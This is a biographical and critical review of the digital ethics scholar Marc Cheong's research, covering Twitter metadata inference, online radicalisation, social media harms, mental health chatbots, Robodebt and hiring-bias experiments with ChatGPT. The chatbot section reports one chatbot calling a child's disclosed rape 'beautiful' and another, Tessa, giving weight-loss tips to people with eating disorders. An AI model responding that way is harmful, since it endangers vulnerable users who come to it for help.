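# Marc Cheong: career and research in digital ethics

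## From Twitter research at Monash to digital ethics at Melbourne

Marc Cheong is a computer scientist who works on the ethics of designing and using digital technology. At the University of Melbourne, he is Senior Lecturer in information systems, the study of how people and organisations use computing, and Deputy Director of the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE). His university profile listed 79 scholarly works in June 2026, most of them co-authored. Their subjects include hiring software, decentralised social media, health data and what migrants need to know when they move country.

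Cheong's first research subject was Twitter, where he wanted to know what else a program could work out about a person from what the site records. Much of his present work concerns the ethics of programs that make such guesses, so his early research, including its weaknesses, is a fair guide to it.

### Twitter at Monash, 2009 to 2013

Cheong earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Monash University, also in Melbourne, and stayed for a PhD. He began studying Twitter in 2009, when it was about three years old, and the earliest academic study of it he could find dated from 2008.

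One of his first publications was *What are you Tweeting about?* (Cheong, 2009), a technical report on Trending Topics, Twitter's live chart of the ten most discussed terms. Cheong monitored the chart to learn what Twitter's users cared about. According to his doctoral thesis, he logged it every five minutes in November 2009, collected 466 topics and sorted them by hand, with help from a website where volunteers explained what each trend meant. Entertainment made up 27 per cent of the topics, sport 20 per cent and general news 5 per cent. He could link 253 of the topics to a country, and 149 of those involved the United States.

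Twitter used a proprietary algorithm to rank the topics in Cheong's survey, so he could record which ones reached the chart and how long they stayed there, but he could not check why. The ranking had very little algorithmic transparency, which is the degree to which outsiders can see and check how an automated system reaches its results.

Monash awarded Cheong a PhD in 2013 and put the thesis, *Inferring social behavior and interaction on twitter by combining metadata about users*, online in 2017. Cheong begins by pointing out that some researchers studied messages, for instance to measure opinion or spot trends, while others studied users and who followed whom. Hardly anyone combined the two, and Cheong thought researchers were missing a good deal as a result.

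Cheong worked with metadata, which is data that describes other data. Twitter metadata includes the time a tweet was posted and the software that sent it, as well as an account's profile name, opening date and number of followers. Cheong wrote programs to collect these records in bulk, and others to infer what the records did not contain, such as users' gender and country, how much effort they had put into an online presence, and how they tended to communicate. His main test set covered one week of November 2011 and contained 7.86 million tweets from 4.49 million accounts.

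Twitter had no field for gender, for example, but many people put a real name on their profile. Cheong's procedure looks up the first name in two lists, one of male names and one of female names, each ranked by how common the names are in American records. If the name is on only one list, the user is assigned that gender. If it is on both, the procedure chooses the list where the name ranks higher. Dorian ranked 870th among men and 2,165th among women, so the procedure counts a Dorian as male. If the name is on neither list, the user's gender stays unassigned.

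The first name is a proxy here, a feature that stands in for a characteristic the system does not have. To test how well it works, Cheong compared the program's judgements with those of a human volunteer on the same names. When the program used rankings from the 1990 US census, the two agreed on 86.6 per cent of 1,000 names from 2009. Agreement fell to 76.9 per cent on another 1,000 names from the 2011 data, which he chose to cover more languages and cultures. It rose to 87.4 per cent when he switched to American birth registrations from 1880 to 2010, which contain far more names.

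These scores measure how closely the program matched another person's guesses from the names, because nobody asked the account holders. The program did worse on the second sample, which included more names from outside the English-speaking world. This looks like algorithmic bias, a systematic difference in how an automated system treats or depicts groups of people. Cheong's comparison of the two samples was in effect a small audit, a systematic test of a system's outputs or data for bias or other faults. But in the thesis he treated the result as an accuracy problem and partly fixed it with better data. When he ran the improved version on 3.9 million profile names from the 2011 collection, it labelled 34 per cent female and 27 per cent male, and could not classify the remaining 39 per cent.

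Location was even harder to determine. Around 61 per cent of the tweets carried no location information, and fewer than 3 per cent had exact coordinates. For the rest, Cheong had to rely on what people had typed into a free-text box on their profile. He could assign a country to fewer than one tweet in five.

He then looked for groups in the inferred data. Among other tools, he used the self-organising map, a method that lays records out on a flat surface so that similar ones end up near each other, without anyone specifying the groups beforehand. Applied to tweets about the 2011 London riots, it produced three clusters. One contained almost all the tweets from Britain, with a sizeable share from mobile phones and many from men. In an addendum to the thesis, Cheong noted that somebody tweeting about the riot from home could, like many rioters, be male, on a phone and close to the scene.

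That is a serious problem because Cheong had practical uses in mind. The thesis also includes a scheme for collecting public reactions to terrorist attacks from Twitter to help the authorities. Police who treated the riot cluster as a list of suspects would wrongly suspect bystanders. Cheong's position on consent at the time was that taking part in Twitter was voluntary and that he studied only public accounts. He did not ask the account owners whether they minded a program guessing their gender.

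### From data analysis to philosophy

After his doctorate, Cheong lectured in human-computer interaction (how people use computers, and how to design for them), worked as a data scientist and held a lectureship in data science. Monash's Faculty of Information Technology gave him its Teaching Excellence Award in 2015. During this period he also applied the skills from his doctorate to questions from other fields. One project compared how craft and mainstream brewers marketed themselves on Twitter, another followed Australian arguments about energy policy, and a third looked for markers of depression in the language of conversations.

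Some time after 2016, Cheong took up a research fellowship in digital ethics at the University of Melbourne. In *Marc Cheong*, a web page he wrote as the fellowship began, he explains his turn to philosophy through his training. He was a computer scientist who had gone on to teach human-computer interaction, and he had become interested in how the "basic building blocks" of algorithms and programming languages affect the way people use systems and, through that, society at large. The name lists in his thesis could illustrate this, though he does not use them as an example. If a programmer picks a table of American first names because it is free and quick to search, that choice determines whose gender the program can recognise.

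Cheong was also drawn to existentialism, the school of Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir, which is concerned with freedom and living authentically. He thought that few people had applied it to social media. On PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he lists existentialism as an interest, along with how technologists can optimise for human flourishing rather than arbitrary standards of efficiency. He also writes there that he stays off Twitter as an exercise of existentialist freedom.

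He continued to work with data analysis. According to the page from the start of the fellowship, he was keen to equip philosophers with data science methods, and he was already doing so with the philosopher Mark Alfano, who became a regular co-author. He has also taken his philosophical work beyond journals. The engineering faculty's page on him mentions an existential analysis of anti-heroes in anime and work on the ethics of deepfaking celebrities in documentaries. In 2024 he spoke at the Swiftposium, an academic conference on Taylor Swift hosted by the university, and wrote a piece on her existential authenticity for the university's magazine.

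### CAIDE

The University of Melbourne established CAIDE in March 2020 to support research across disciplines on new technology and its governance, according to CAIDE's *Our Vision*. The centre singles out the risks of biased decisions, poor-quality decisions and decisions that nobody scrutinises. Its first co-directors were Jeannie Paterson, a law professor, and Tim Miller, a computer scientist. Paterson still runs the centre, and the Broad Institute's speaker note *Jeannie Marie Paterson* lists her as its founding Director.

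When CAIDE launched, its partners were law, engineering, arts and science, according to the University of Melbourne's *New centre to address AI and digital ethics*. CAIDE now describes itself as jointly founded by Melbourne Law School and the Faculty of Engineering and Information Technology. Its member faculties are Arts, Education, and Medicine, Dentistry and Health Sciences, and science is no longer listed.

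The centre launched in the first months of the pandemic, and Paterson used the occasion to argue that the public health benefits of digital control measures were as obvious as their threat to privacy. During the lockdowns, the centre's work on software that monitors students during online exams drew attention. Since then, it has put much of its effort into teaching and public explanation. According to CAIDE's *2024 Annual Report*, staff taught 712 students that year, 400 of them in a single subject on the ethics of AI, and published 26 peer-reviewed works. They also ran five closed policy forums on topics such as deepfakes in elections and generative AI's effect on copyright. Abroad, the centre trained Vietnamese lawyers to advise on new technologies and worked with Indian partners on inclusive design in digital healthcare.

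The university has renewed the centre's funding for another five years. In Melbourne Law School's *From education to precision use, AI Centre eyes next five years*, Paterson says the centre will next move from general explanation to particular problems, including deepfakes and the use of AI in courts, mental health care and education.

Sources give different titles for Cheong at CAIDE. During 2024, Simon Coghlan, a moral philosopher, became the centre's first Deputy Director, and Cheong became Associate Director. Cheong had become co-Deputy Director by the time the directors wrote their note for that year's report. The faculty page and the PhilPeople entry still list him as Associate Director, but in June 2026 CAIDE's *People* page listed both men as Deputy Directors and Cheong also as Digital Ethics Advisor. The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln also calls him Deputy Director in its author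 note for *Transition to Digital Ethics*, his 2026 book with Coghlan. Deputy Director is therefore the title to use in late 2026.

Cheong and Shanton Chang, a professor of information systems, lead the centre's research theme on AI, society and the digital divide. In July 2024 Cheong gave evidence to a committee of Australia's House of Representatives inquiring into the digital transformation of workplaces, a subject closely related to the hiring experiments he has run with Leah Ruppanner and others.

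### Fellowships, awards and grants

Cheong holds two further titles, both of which appear in the biography CAIDE's *Marc Cheong*: Senior Fellow at Melbourne Law School, and Honorary Senior Fellow of the Burnet Institute, a medical research institute in Melbourne. His main honours and grants since the doctorate, several of them shared with colleagues, are these:

| Year | Honour or grant | Awarding body or type of funding |
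|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Teaching Excellence Award | Faculty of Information Technology, Monash |
| 2019 | Place among the ten best philosophy articles of 2018 | *Philosopher's Annual* |
| 2021 | Honorary Senior Fellowship | Burnet Institute |
| 2022 | Kit Dampney Prize, at the Australasian Conference on Information Systems | ACPHIS, the council of Australian information systems professors |
| 2024 | Top Paper Award for a crowd-sourced dictionary of moral language (shared) | International Communication Association |
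| 2024 | C$25,000 for a project on anti-racism and technology ethics (shared) | Canadian government |
| 2024 | A$9,500 to study whether computing undergraduates can handle the ethical side of their work (shared) | University of Melbourne |
| 2025 | "Institutional Support" | International research grant |
| 2026 | "Virtue Signaling Through AI Influencers" | Domestic research grant |

The *Philosopher's Annual* selection is unusual for someone whose degrees are both in computing. Cheong also worked under research contracts in 2022, one on intellectual humility and another on bias in hospital emergency triage notes.

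The 2026 grant funds a comparison of Germany and Australia. AI influencers are computer-generated characters with social media followings, and virtue signalling is displaying moral commitments to look good. Such a character can post about the environment or equality but cannot act on either, so any moral credit followers give it may go to the company that runs the account.

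## Arguments about social media, chatbots and automated government decisions

In his philosophical work, Cheong mostly asks who is to blame when a digital system harms people. His answers tend to begin with the system's design, such as how a news site sorts its stories, which posts a feed puts first, or whether anyone checks a debt notice before it goes out. He and his co-authors argue largely from examples and other people's research, so much of the strength of their general claims depends on how well the examples support them.

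### Online radicalisation

In *Technological Seduction and Self-Radicalization*, Alfano, Carter and Cheong (2018) asked how people come to hold extreme views through what they read online, without a recruiter. One of their cases is Dylann Roof, who killed nine people at a church in Charleston. Prosecutors said he had formed his white supremacist convictions on his own, using the internet. Cheong was included in The Philosopher's Annual for this article.

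Cheong had a fairly small part in the paper. Alfano and J. Adam Carter, another philosopher, conceived it and did most of the drafting. Cheong joined to help with data analysis, according to the University of Glasgow's note on the article for Britain's 2021 research assessment.

The argument is based on a four-step model of seduction. The seducer claims to know what someone is thinking, and that person agrees. The seducer then suggests an action, and the person goes along with it. Alfano, Carter and Cheong think a website can act as the seducer in two ways.

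Cheong and his co-authors use the term "top-down seduction" for cases where designers impose their own categories on every reader. On the American site The Daily Caller, a menu headed "The Issues" listed only defence, education and energy. A reader who picks one has partly accepted that these are the issues. Breitbart, a far-right news site, had a tag for "Black Crime" and none for white crime. Cheong and his co-authors also mapped the most prominent tags on Breitbart, the public broadcaster NPR and the Huffington Post, linking tags that appeared on the same stories. This work presumably drew on Cheong's data skills. The maps differed sharply. Breitbart's featured Mexican cartels, Muslim terrorists and threats to gun ownership, while those of the other two sites also included subjects such as attacks on gay people and space exploration.

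In bottom-up seduction, a search engine uses the search histories of a person and similar people to suggest questions, and then ranks the answers. Cheong and his co-authors hold that reasoning consists of asking and answering questions, so on their view the user has contributed very little of it. In their example, someone types "alt", meaning to look up alternative energy. Google suggests "alt right", the user is curious, and the top result is a YouTube video from *The Atlantic* about the white nationalist Richard Spencer. Two automatically played videos later, the user is watching a white supremacist channel.

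The paper uses dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems whose present state affects how they change next, to explain why people get stuck. An attractor is a set of states towards which such a system moves from anywhere nearby. Each click on a slanted site makes the next one more likely. A reader who gives up Breitbart and searches Google instead may only be swapping one attractor for another, because the search results reflect the reader's past clicks.

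They do not want to abolish attractors, since some are useful. Search engines could pause query suggestions after a few rounds until the user takes a break, or return more varied results. Software could also look for pages with many incoming links and few outgoing ones, and a team of computer scientists, social scientists and humanists could then check what those pages contain. They want regulation and heavy fines for designers who seduce users on purpose.

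One objection is that this argument blames the wrong party. Cheong and his co-authors cite Omotoyinbo, who calls the internet user the criminal and the net a "guiltless accomplice". Millions of people saw the same menus and suggestions as Roof and killed nobody, so perhaps the explanation lies in Roof. Cheong and his co-authors reply that technical systems can favour some political attitudes over others, and that they are not looking for a single cause. That is fair, because a design can raise a risk for everyone even if few people act on it. But then it matters how much the design raises the risk, and the article gives no estimate. The tag maps show what Breitbart published, not what its readers came to believe. Cheong and his co-authors found the path from "alt" to white supremacy in their own searches, and they do not know how many people have followed it.

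### Three faults in social media

Cheong continued to work with Alfano, including on a study of how people discussed vaccines on Twitter early in the pandemic. *Social Media Harms as a Trilemma* (Cheong, 2022), a sole-authored position paper that grew out of two talks, sets out his general view of what is wrong with social media. It uses a standard model from systems design that divides an information system into a layer that stores data, a layer of rules that process it and a layer that people see and use. Cheong finds one main fault in each layer.

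An invented case shows how they work together. Suppose a singer with 20 million followers posts that a vaccine makes people infertile.

The data layer holds the network of who follows whom. Early social networks such as MySpace mostly used two-way friendships, but the singer's fans have an asymmetric connection, meaning they follow the singer, who need not follow them back. The post can reach 20 million people, while a nurse among the fans who knows it is false has no comparable way to reply. Popular accounts also attract new followers more easily, which widens the gap. Fans who treat likes and reposts as a kind of currency may also turn on the nurse for objecting.

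In the middle layer, an algorithm decides whose feeds the post appears in and how high up. Social media companies tune these algorithms for engagement, meaning the time and attention people give to the site. Fans who love the post and doctors who are angered by it both count as engaged, so the algorithm, which doesn't check whether vaccines cause infertility, may spread the post to people who have never followed the singer.

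The next layer is the screen, where users can repost the claim with one tap and a verified badge marks the account as genuine, which some readers will take as a reason to believe the claim. Cheong also puts the company's governance in this layer. He calls some of its choices "audacious", meaning bold and disrespectful to users. His main examples come from the Facebook Files, internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked to *The Wall Street Journal*. They showed that Facebook had separate rules for politicians and other prominent users, so it might leave the singer's post up when it would remove an ordinary user's.

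Cheong's other image, the many-headed Hydra, fits the three faults better than "trilemma" does, because he stresses that they reinforce one another. If the company switched off the ranking algorithm and showed posts in chronological order, the singer's claim would still reach the followers who logged in that day. Strictly speaking, a trilemma is a choice between three bad options, or a set of three goals of which only two can be achieved together. A platform can have all three faults at once, as most do, and nothing in his argument implies that repairing one makes another worse. The conflict in the paper is between companies, which earn money from engagement, and users, who would be better off if the sites served their knowledge and well-being.

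Most of Cheong's doubts about his own remedies come from that conflict. Platforms could hide the number of likes, as Instagram had begun to do, to make popular accounts less influential. He calls this a step in the right direction but asks whether Instagram did it to sell more advertising. Users could adjust their own feeds, and epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) could audit the algorithms with data scientists, but he expects companies to resist anything that threatens revenue.

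He is no more confident about the design fixes. Verified badges are meant to build trust, yet in 2020 hackers took over verified Twitter accounts to run a cryptocurrency scam. Fact-checking requires companies to accept the role of gatekeeper, and nobody can check everything. He also mentions proposals to teach users to spot false news, to nationalise or break up the platforms, and to create an open standard so that no single company is in charge. He ends by advising users to think critically about sources and to know when to go on a "social media diet".

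The claim about algorithms is the easiest of the three to test, though Cheong supports it mainly with journalism and leaked company research. In one leaked survey, one in eight Facebook users reported compulsive use that affected their sleep, but the survey does not isolate the ranking algorithm as the cause. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the algorithm's effect in a field experiment, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, they reordered the X feeds of 1,256 participants so that some saw more posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and others saw fewer. This shifted participants' feelings about the other party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale.

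So the order of posts can change attitudes by itself, as Cheong assumed, although the effect over ten days was small. The experiment measured hostility rather than belief in false claims, and it did not compare a feed ranked for engagement with an unranked one. His stronger claim that ranking for engagement damages what people know therefore needs other evidence.

### Social media without a single owner

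Cheong developed the idea of an open standard further with colleagues in information systems. In *Decentralised Social Media*, Marx and Cheong reviewed the research and found that most of it concerned technical implementation. They called for more work on how decentralised networks affect individuals, organisations and society.

*Decentralized Social Media* (Ciriello, Marx and colleagues, 2025), with Cheong as third author, compares centralised and decentralised networks in detail. On a centralised platform such as Facebook, one company owns the software, data and servers. A decentralised network consists of many servers that exchange messages through shared, open-source rules. On Mastodon, for instance, the people who run each server set their own moderation rules. Bluesky, which the paper classes as a hybrid, lets users choose a ranking algorithm from a marketplace.

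Their main addition to the 2022 paper is user stewardship, in which people manage their own data, content and identity, and their say in decisions, or appoint someone to do it for them. A steward need not legally own anything but must look after the user's interests. They contrast this with Meta, which gets 99 per cent of its revenue from advertising and has a duty to its shareholders. They also note Meta's decision to scale down fact-checking, which supports Cheong's earlier doubt that companies would remain gatekeepers.

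Decentralisation therefore addresses, in principle, two of the three faults he identifies, the algorithms and the governance. It does much less about asymmetric connections. A singer can have millions of one-way followers on Bluesky too, and some decentralised networks add other inequalities. Steem, which pays users in cryptocurrency, gives more voting power to those who own more of its tokens. The authors admit that such networks can end up exploiting users much as corporate ones do. They also list slow decisions, uneven moderation and unstable funding as problems.

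*Beyond Corporate Social Media Platforms* (2024) examines Mastodon as a source of knowledge and finds that its openness may help users avoid the biases of large corporate sites. But it also warns of technical elitism, ignorance about race among white users, and isolated communities where bad information circulates unchallenged. A server whose members all believe a false claim could decline to moderate it.

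The more immediate limit on decentralised networks is their size. Ciriello and colleagues count 10 million users for Mastodon and 27 million for Bluesky, against 3 billion for Facebook. Bluesky had 1 million a year earlier, so people will move in large numbers when they want to. Ciriello and colleagues leave open whether these networks will ever be more than a niche.

### Chatbots for mental health

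*To chat or bot to chat* (Coghlan, Leins et al., 2023) examines chatbots that offer mental health information, advice or therapy. Cheong was one of its six authors, and the lead author was Simon Coghlan, his fellow Deputy Director at CAIDE.

The paper describes ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wanted to show how superficial conversation with a machine was. His assistant began confiding in the program despite knowing this.

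The authors assess chatbots using five principles. Four come from medical ethics: do no harm (non-maleficence), do some good (beneficence), respect people's values and choices (autonomy), and treat people fairly (justice). The fifth, explicability, comes from AI ethics. It means that users should know how the system works and what it does with their data, and that someone should be accountable for the results. The authors apply these principles to four issues and make a recommendation on each.

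| Issue | Main principles | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots lack a therapist's empathy and skill, and need human supervision | Beneficence, non-maleficence | Define the problem first, then weigh risks against benefits, and do so again when the system changes or closes |
| Evidence that they work is thin | Beneficence, non-maleficence, justice | Demand stronger evidence where the stakes are higher, such as clinical trials for people at high risk, and tell users how good it is |
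| They may collect sensitive data or learn from unrepresentative data | Autonomy, justice, explicability | Explain data use clearly, train on representative data, keep records secure and plan for what happens to them later |
| Users may disclose crimes such as child abuse | Justice, beneficence, non-maleficence | Consider scanning for such messages and passing them to an experienced human, who decides whether to report |

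None of the principles is absolute. If the alternative is a long waiting list, a chatbot that offers some temporary help may be justified despite its risks. The paper acknowledges that this requires judgement, but it limits the framework because two clinics could accept all five principles, weigh them differently and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

In *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 articles on AI systems in the role of therapist. Privacy came up in 62 of them, fairness in 41 and effectiveness in 38, so the issues covered in the 2023 paper concern many others in the field. The review also includes a case that supports the 2023 paper's attention to disclosed crimes. Someone posing as a child told a mental health chatbot about being raped, and it replied that this showed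 how much the user cared about connection, which was "really kind of beautiful".

The most common specific worry in the review, however, was how a chatbot responds when a user is suicidal or in another crisis. Coghlan and his co-authors mention people at risk and suggest handing emergencies to a human, but they do not discuss suicide as a separate issue. They also say little about dependence. They count emotional connection as a possible benefit for lonely people, whereas several authors in the review fear that a chatbot companion that is always available and positive will leave some users lonelier. Harmful advice is another gap. The US National Eating Disorders Association had to take its chatbot, Tessa, offline after it gave weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders.

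These counts show what concerns scholars, not how often the harms occur, and only 11 of the 101 articles used empirical methods. The review's search ended in September 2024. It cites some studies with positive effects but still calls for research comparing chatbots with human therapists. The recommendation to match the evidence to the stakes is therefore well supported.

The paper's description of the technology has aged more. In 2023 it compared the support from many chatbots to a self-help book, and it addressed its advice to the people who design, sell or prescribe them. Someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot may have no therapist involved, and its maker may never have offered it as therapy. In that situation, nobody has carried out the paper's first recommendation, which is to decide whether a chatbot should be doing this job.

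### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, ran from 2016 to 2020. According to Moynihan's *Robodebt*, the government hoped to save $4.77 billion, but a federal court ruled the scheme unlawful and the government agreed to a $1.8 billion settlement. A royal commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Cheong responded within days in an article written with Toby Murray, a computer scientist, and Jeannie Paterson of CAIDE.

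The scheme's fault was that it averaged income. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with the fortnightly payments from Centrelink, the welfare agency. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have an average income of $1,000 a fortnight. That person would appear to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, and would get a debt notice despite having declared everything correctly.

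The statistician Noel Cressie also argues, in The Conversation's *Robodebt not only broke the laws of the land*, that averaging income should have produced credits as well as debts. Under Jensen's inequality, a payment calculated from average income generally differs from the average of payments calculated fortnight by fortnight, and the error can go either way.

Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, stress how simple the program was. Its rules came from people and not from data. This sets it apart from machine-learning systems, which people often associate with algorithmic bias because they can pick up prejudices from their training data. The authors argue that the people behind Robodebt's rules worked in a political culture that saw welfare recipients as potential cheats. They add that because the program was so simple, its harms were "entirely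 predictable from the outset".

The case for bias is stronger against how officials used the averages than against averaging itself, which is not a prejudice against anyone. Officials treated a mismatch as a debt and left the recipient to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before. Many people no longer had them and could not contest the claim. The scheme had also removed the compliance officers who used to investigate discrepancies and contact recipients. Restoring these officers would have helped only if they were free to reject the average, because officers whose job was to approve the program's figures would have sent out the same wrong notices.

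The paper puts the scheme's final cost to the government at A$565 million, which cannot include the whole settlement. Its remedies are mostly institutional: more transparency, clear accountability, and public servants willing to tell ministers that a plan is illegal. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) had likewise blamed both organisational and technical failures. The court objected to Robodebt's method, which the code carried out correctly, so better code alone would not have fixed the scheme.

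### The book with Coghlan, and advanced AI

Cheong and Coghlan have since written an introductory book on this kind of material, *Transition to Digital Ethics* (2025). It covers AI, smartphones and automated decision-making, among other technologies, and explains how ethical theory can help people recognise and reduce harm. A bookseller's page dates the electronic edition 1 December 2025, so 2025 is a better date for the book than 2026. The book has 144 pages, and the seven chapters listed by Kriso, an Estonian bookseller, move from current problems through philosophical theory to practice.

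Cheong's author page at Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, lists six articles, on Taylor Swift, hiring software that disadvantages parents, Robodebt, social media censorship, the 2020 Twitter hack and COVID-19 tracking apps. The Robodebt article comes closest to general AI policy. In it, Cheong and his co-authors urged the Australian government, which was then consulting on safe and responsible AI, to remember that Robodebt had caused large-scale harm without using machine learning. None of the six articles is about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), catastrophic risk or a pause in development, and Cheong's public writing does not indicate his views on the larger risks of advanced AI.

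## Experiments on gender and parenthood in hiring

Cheong did most of his research on hiring with three colleagues at the University of Melbourne. Leah Ruppanner is a sociologist who studies gender and work, and Lea Frermann is a computer scientist who studies how programs process language. Sheilla Njoto won a CAIDE scholarship and, in December 2020, began a PhD on how hiring algorithms discriminate against women. Ruppanner, Cheong and Frermann supervised her PhD, according to the University of Melbourne's *Gendered algorithms*.

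### Recruiters, and algorithms that copy them

The first study started before Njoto's doctorate. UniBank, an Australian bank for people who work or study at universities, paid for it. The University of Melbourne's *Exploring the Ethical Implications of AI Bias* lists Cheong, Ruppanner, Reeva Lederman and Tony Wirth as the researchers. They asked 40 postgraduate students with some hiring experience to act as recruiters, and gave them real CVs from people who had applied for jobs at a bank.

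Women's Agenda's *Job hiring algorithms are disadvantaging women* describes how recruiters assessed CVs for three jobs: data analyst, which mostly men do; recruitment officer, which mostly women do; and finance officer, which is fairly balanced. Half the recruiters saw CVs with the applicants' real genders, and half saw them with the genders reversed. They ranked the candidates and chose a top three and a bottom three for each job.

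UniBank's *Multiple sources of bias lead to unfavourable outcomes for women* (2020) reports that the panel of recruiters ranked women, on average, four places lower than men for the finance job and two and a half places lower for the data job. The panel also ranked men higher for the recruitment job, and female recruiters favoured men about as much as male recruiters did. The recruiters had told the researchers that they were judging experience, education and keywords.

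The researchers wrote that there was "something distinct about the men's CVs" beyond experience, qualifications and education. But the same CVs went out under both men's and women's names, so the recruiters were most likely responding to the man's name at the top.

Cheong and his colleagues then built algorithms to copy the panel's preferences. Accounts of the results conflict. The University of Melbourne's headline is *Entry barriers for women are amplified by AI in recruitment algorithms*, but UniBank reports that machine ranking did not share the panel's bias and judged candidates more fairly. The two may be describing different programs. A program that ranks CVs by keywords and experience does not use names, so it cannot reproduce a preference for men's names, whereas one that learns from the panel's past choices will copy that preference if its data make this possible.

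Even the fairer kind of ranking could hurt women. The algorithm found more relevant experience in the men's CVs and a better keyword match in the women's. Ruppanner pointed out that women have less experience because they take time off to care for others, so a program that rewards experience will rank them lower. Cheong similarly noted that even if an employer removes every name, a program that favours an unbroken work history will still disadvantage women who took time out, because the career gap acts as a proxy for gender.

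Cheong also warned that more advanced "black box" systems, which run without transparency or human oversight, could amplify whatever bias they start with. The team's algorithms were simple, so the study did not test this.

SEEK, one of Australia's largest jobs sites, responded by pointing to its sustainability report, in which it accepts that AI can learn discrimination from human behaviour. As an example of a remedy, SEEK suggests removing names from CVs before using them in models. This would help if the bias came through the name, as it apparently did with the panel, but it would not address the career gaps Cheong raised. The researchers recommended training for human resources staff, regular audits of hiring by gender, transparent algorithms and quotas.

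The panel was small and artificial, consisting of forty students with no job to fill. Reversing the genders gave good evidence that these students favoured men, but the figure of four places is a poor guide to what a bank's own recruiters would do.

### What the wording of a CV gives away

The second study, *Professional Presentation and Projected Power* (Yang, Njoto and colleagues, 2022), examined what is left in a CV once the name is removed. Cheong was its third author. The team paid 2,000 full-time workers in the United States, half of them women, to submit a CV as if they were applying for their next promotion. The team asked participants to copy from an existing CV, which may explain the median time of only 11 minutes. After discarding unusable responses, the team had 1,789 CVs from 16 occupations.

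The team first looked at verbs, using an existing list that labels about 2,000 of them by how much power they imply the subject has relative to others. For example, "lead" implies high power and "assist" implies low power. The team fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a CV changes the odds that a woman wrote it, and controlled for occupation and CV length. Women used significantly more low-power verbs, such as "assist", "learn" and "need". They also used more equal-power verbs, such as "analyze" and "perform". Women and men did not differ significantly in their use of high-power verbs.

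The list also labels verbs by agency, roughly how active and decisive the person sounds. Men used more high-agency verbs, such as "exceed", but also more low-agency ones, such as "stay". Yang and colleagues report that neither difference was significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each difference when several are tested at once, because one may look significant by chance. The published p-values (the chance of a difference at least this large if there were really none) are 0.032 for high agency and 0.007 for low agency. If the team had corrected only for the six kinds of verb, the low-agency result would have been significant, with a threshold of 0.0125, so they presumably counted more comparisons.

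A bigger problem is that women tend to hold lower-ranking jobs within an occupation, and the regression controls for occupation but not for rank. In education, for example, "lead" and "technology" were typical of men's CVs, and "child" and "elementary" of women's. A teaching assistant who writes "assisted" is describing the job accurately. The verbs therefore cannot show that women undersell themselves, and Yang and colleagues say that later research should separate word choice from real differences in work.

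The team then trained programs to guess the author's gender from the text. One used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The team scored the guesses with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. For women, precision is the share of CVs labelled "woman" that women wrote, and recall is the share of women's CVs that the program labelled correctly. The final score was the average of the F1 scores for each gender, and a perfect program would score 1.

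| Text the program received | RoBERTa, all CVs | RoBERTa, balanced CVs | Logistic regression, balanced CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Names and pronouns masked | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| All named entities removed | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Baseline: random guesses | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Baseline: always the majority gender | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Named entities include people, places and organisations, such as a women's college. The majority baseline, which gives every CV the same gender label, scores lower than random guessing because it scores zero for the other gender.

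The first column covers 1,503 CVs, after the team left out those with very few or very many verbs. A program could do well on these just by learning which occupations employ mostly women. That doesn't work on the balanced set of 1,118 CVs, which has equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. Scores on this set were lower but still above chance. RoBERTa's 0.57 is unusual. Its results in that condition varied widely between runs, probably because the set was small, while the simpler logistic regression stayed at 0.66 throughout.

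So the remaining words carry information about gender. But the experiment is a weak test of how much names matter, because the team had told participants to leave out their own names and their employers' names. If there were few names to mask, masking them could hardly lower the score. The programs were also trained specifically to find gender. A hiring program has a different task and may not use the same clues, so the study shows that such a program could discriminate by wording, but not that any does.

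### ChatGPT and parental leave

The four main collaborators next tested ChatGPT, a program that employers could use. In *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, Frermann, Njoto and colleagues (2023) asked it to rate how qualified applicants were on a scale from zero to 100. They wrote strong CVs for six occupations, changed the names to signal a man or a woman, and added a gap for parental leave to half of the CVs.

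ChatGPT rated each CV 30 times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same request. Commercial hiring software can have the same problem. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two recruitment platforms published in July 2026, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts.

The researchers found no difference between men and women. However, applicants with a parental leave gap got lower scores in all six occupations, whether they were mothers or fathers. Since women take more of this leave, an equal penalty for mothers and fathers would still hurt more women than men, which Cheong had warned about in 2020.

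The article's title names parenthood as the cause, but the experiment could not separate the effect of being a parent from that of being out of work. Doing so would have required parents with no employment gap, or applicants with an equally long gap for another reason, such as illness. The researchers also acknowledged that they did not know whether employers would use ChatGPT to rate CVs.

In an early test by New York University researchers, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude wrongly rejected some applicants with parenting-related gaps in employment, but Google's Bard did not, according to NYU Tandon's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring*.

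Models released since the ChatGPT of 2023 behave differently on gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared thirteen models on paired CVs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from the period of the Melbourne test, was the only one that favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gap. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, had already found that all 22 models tested favoured women.

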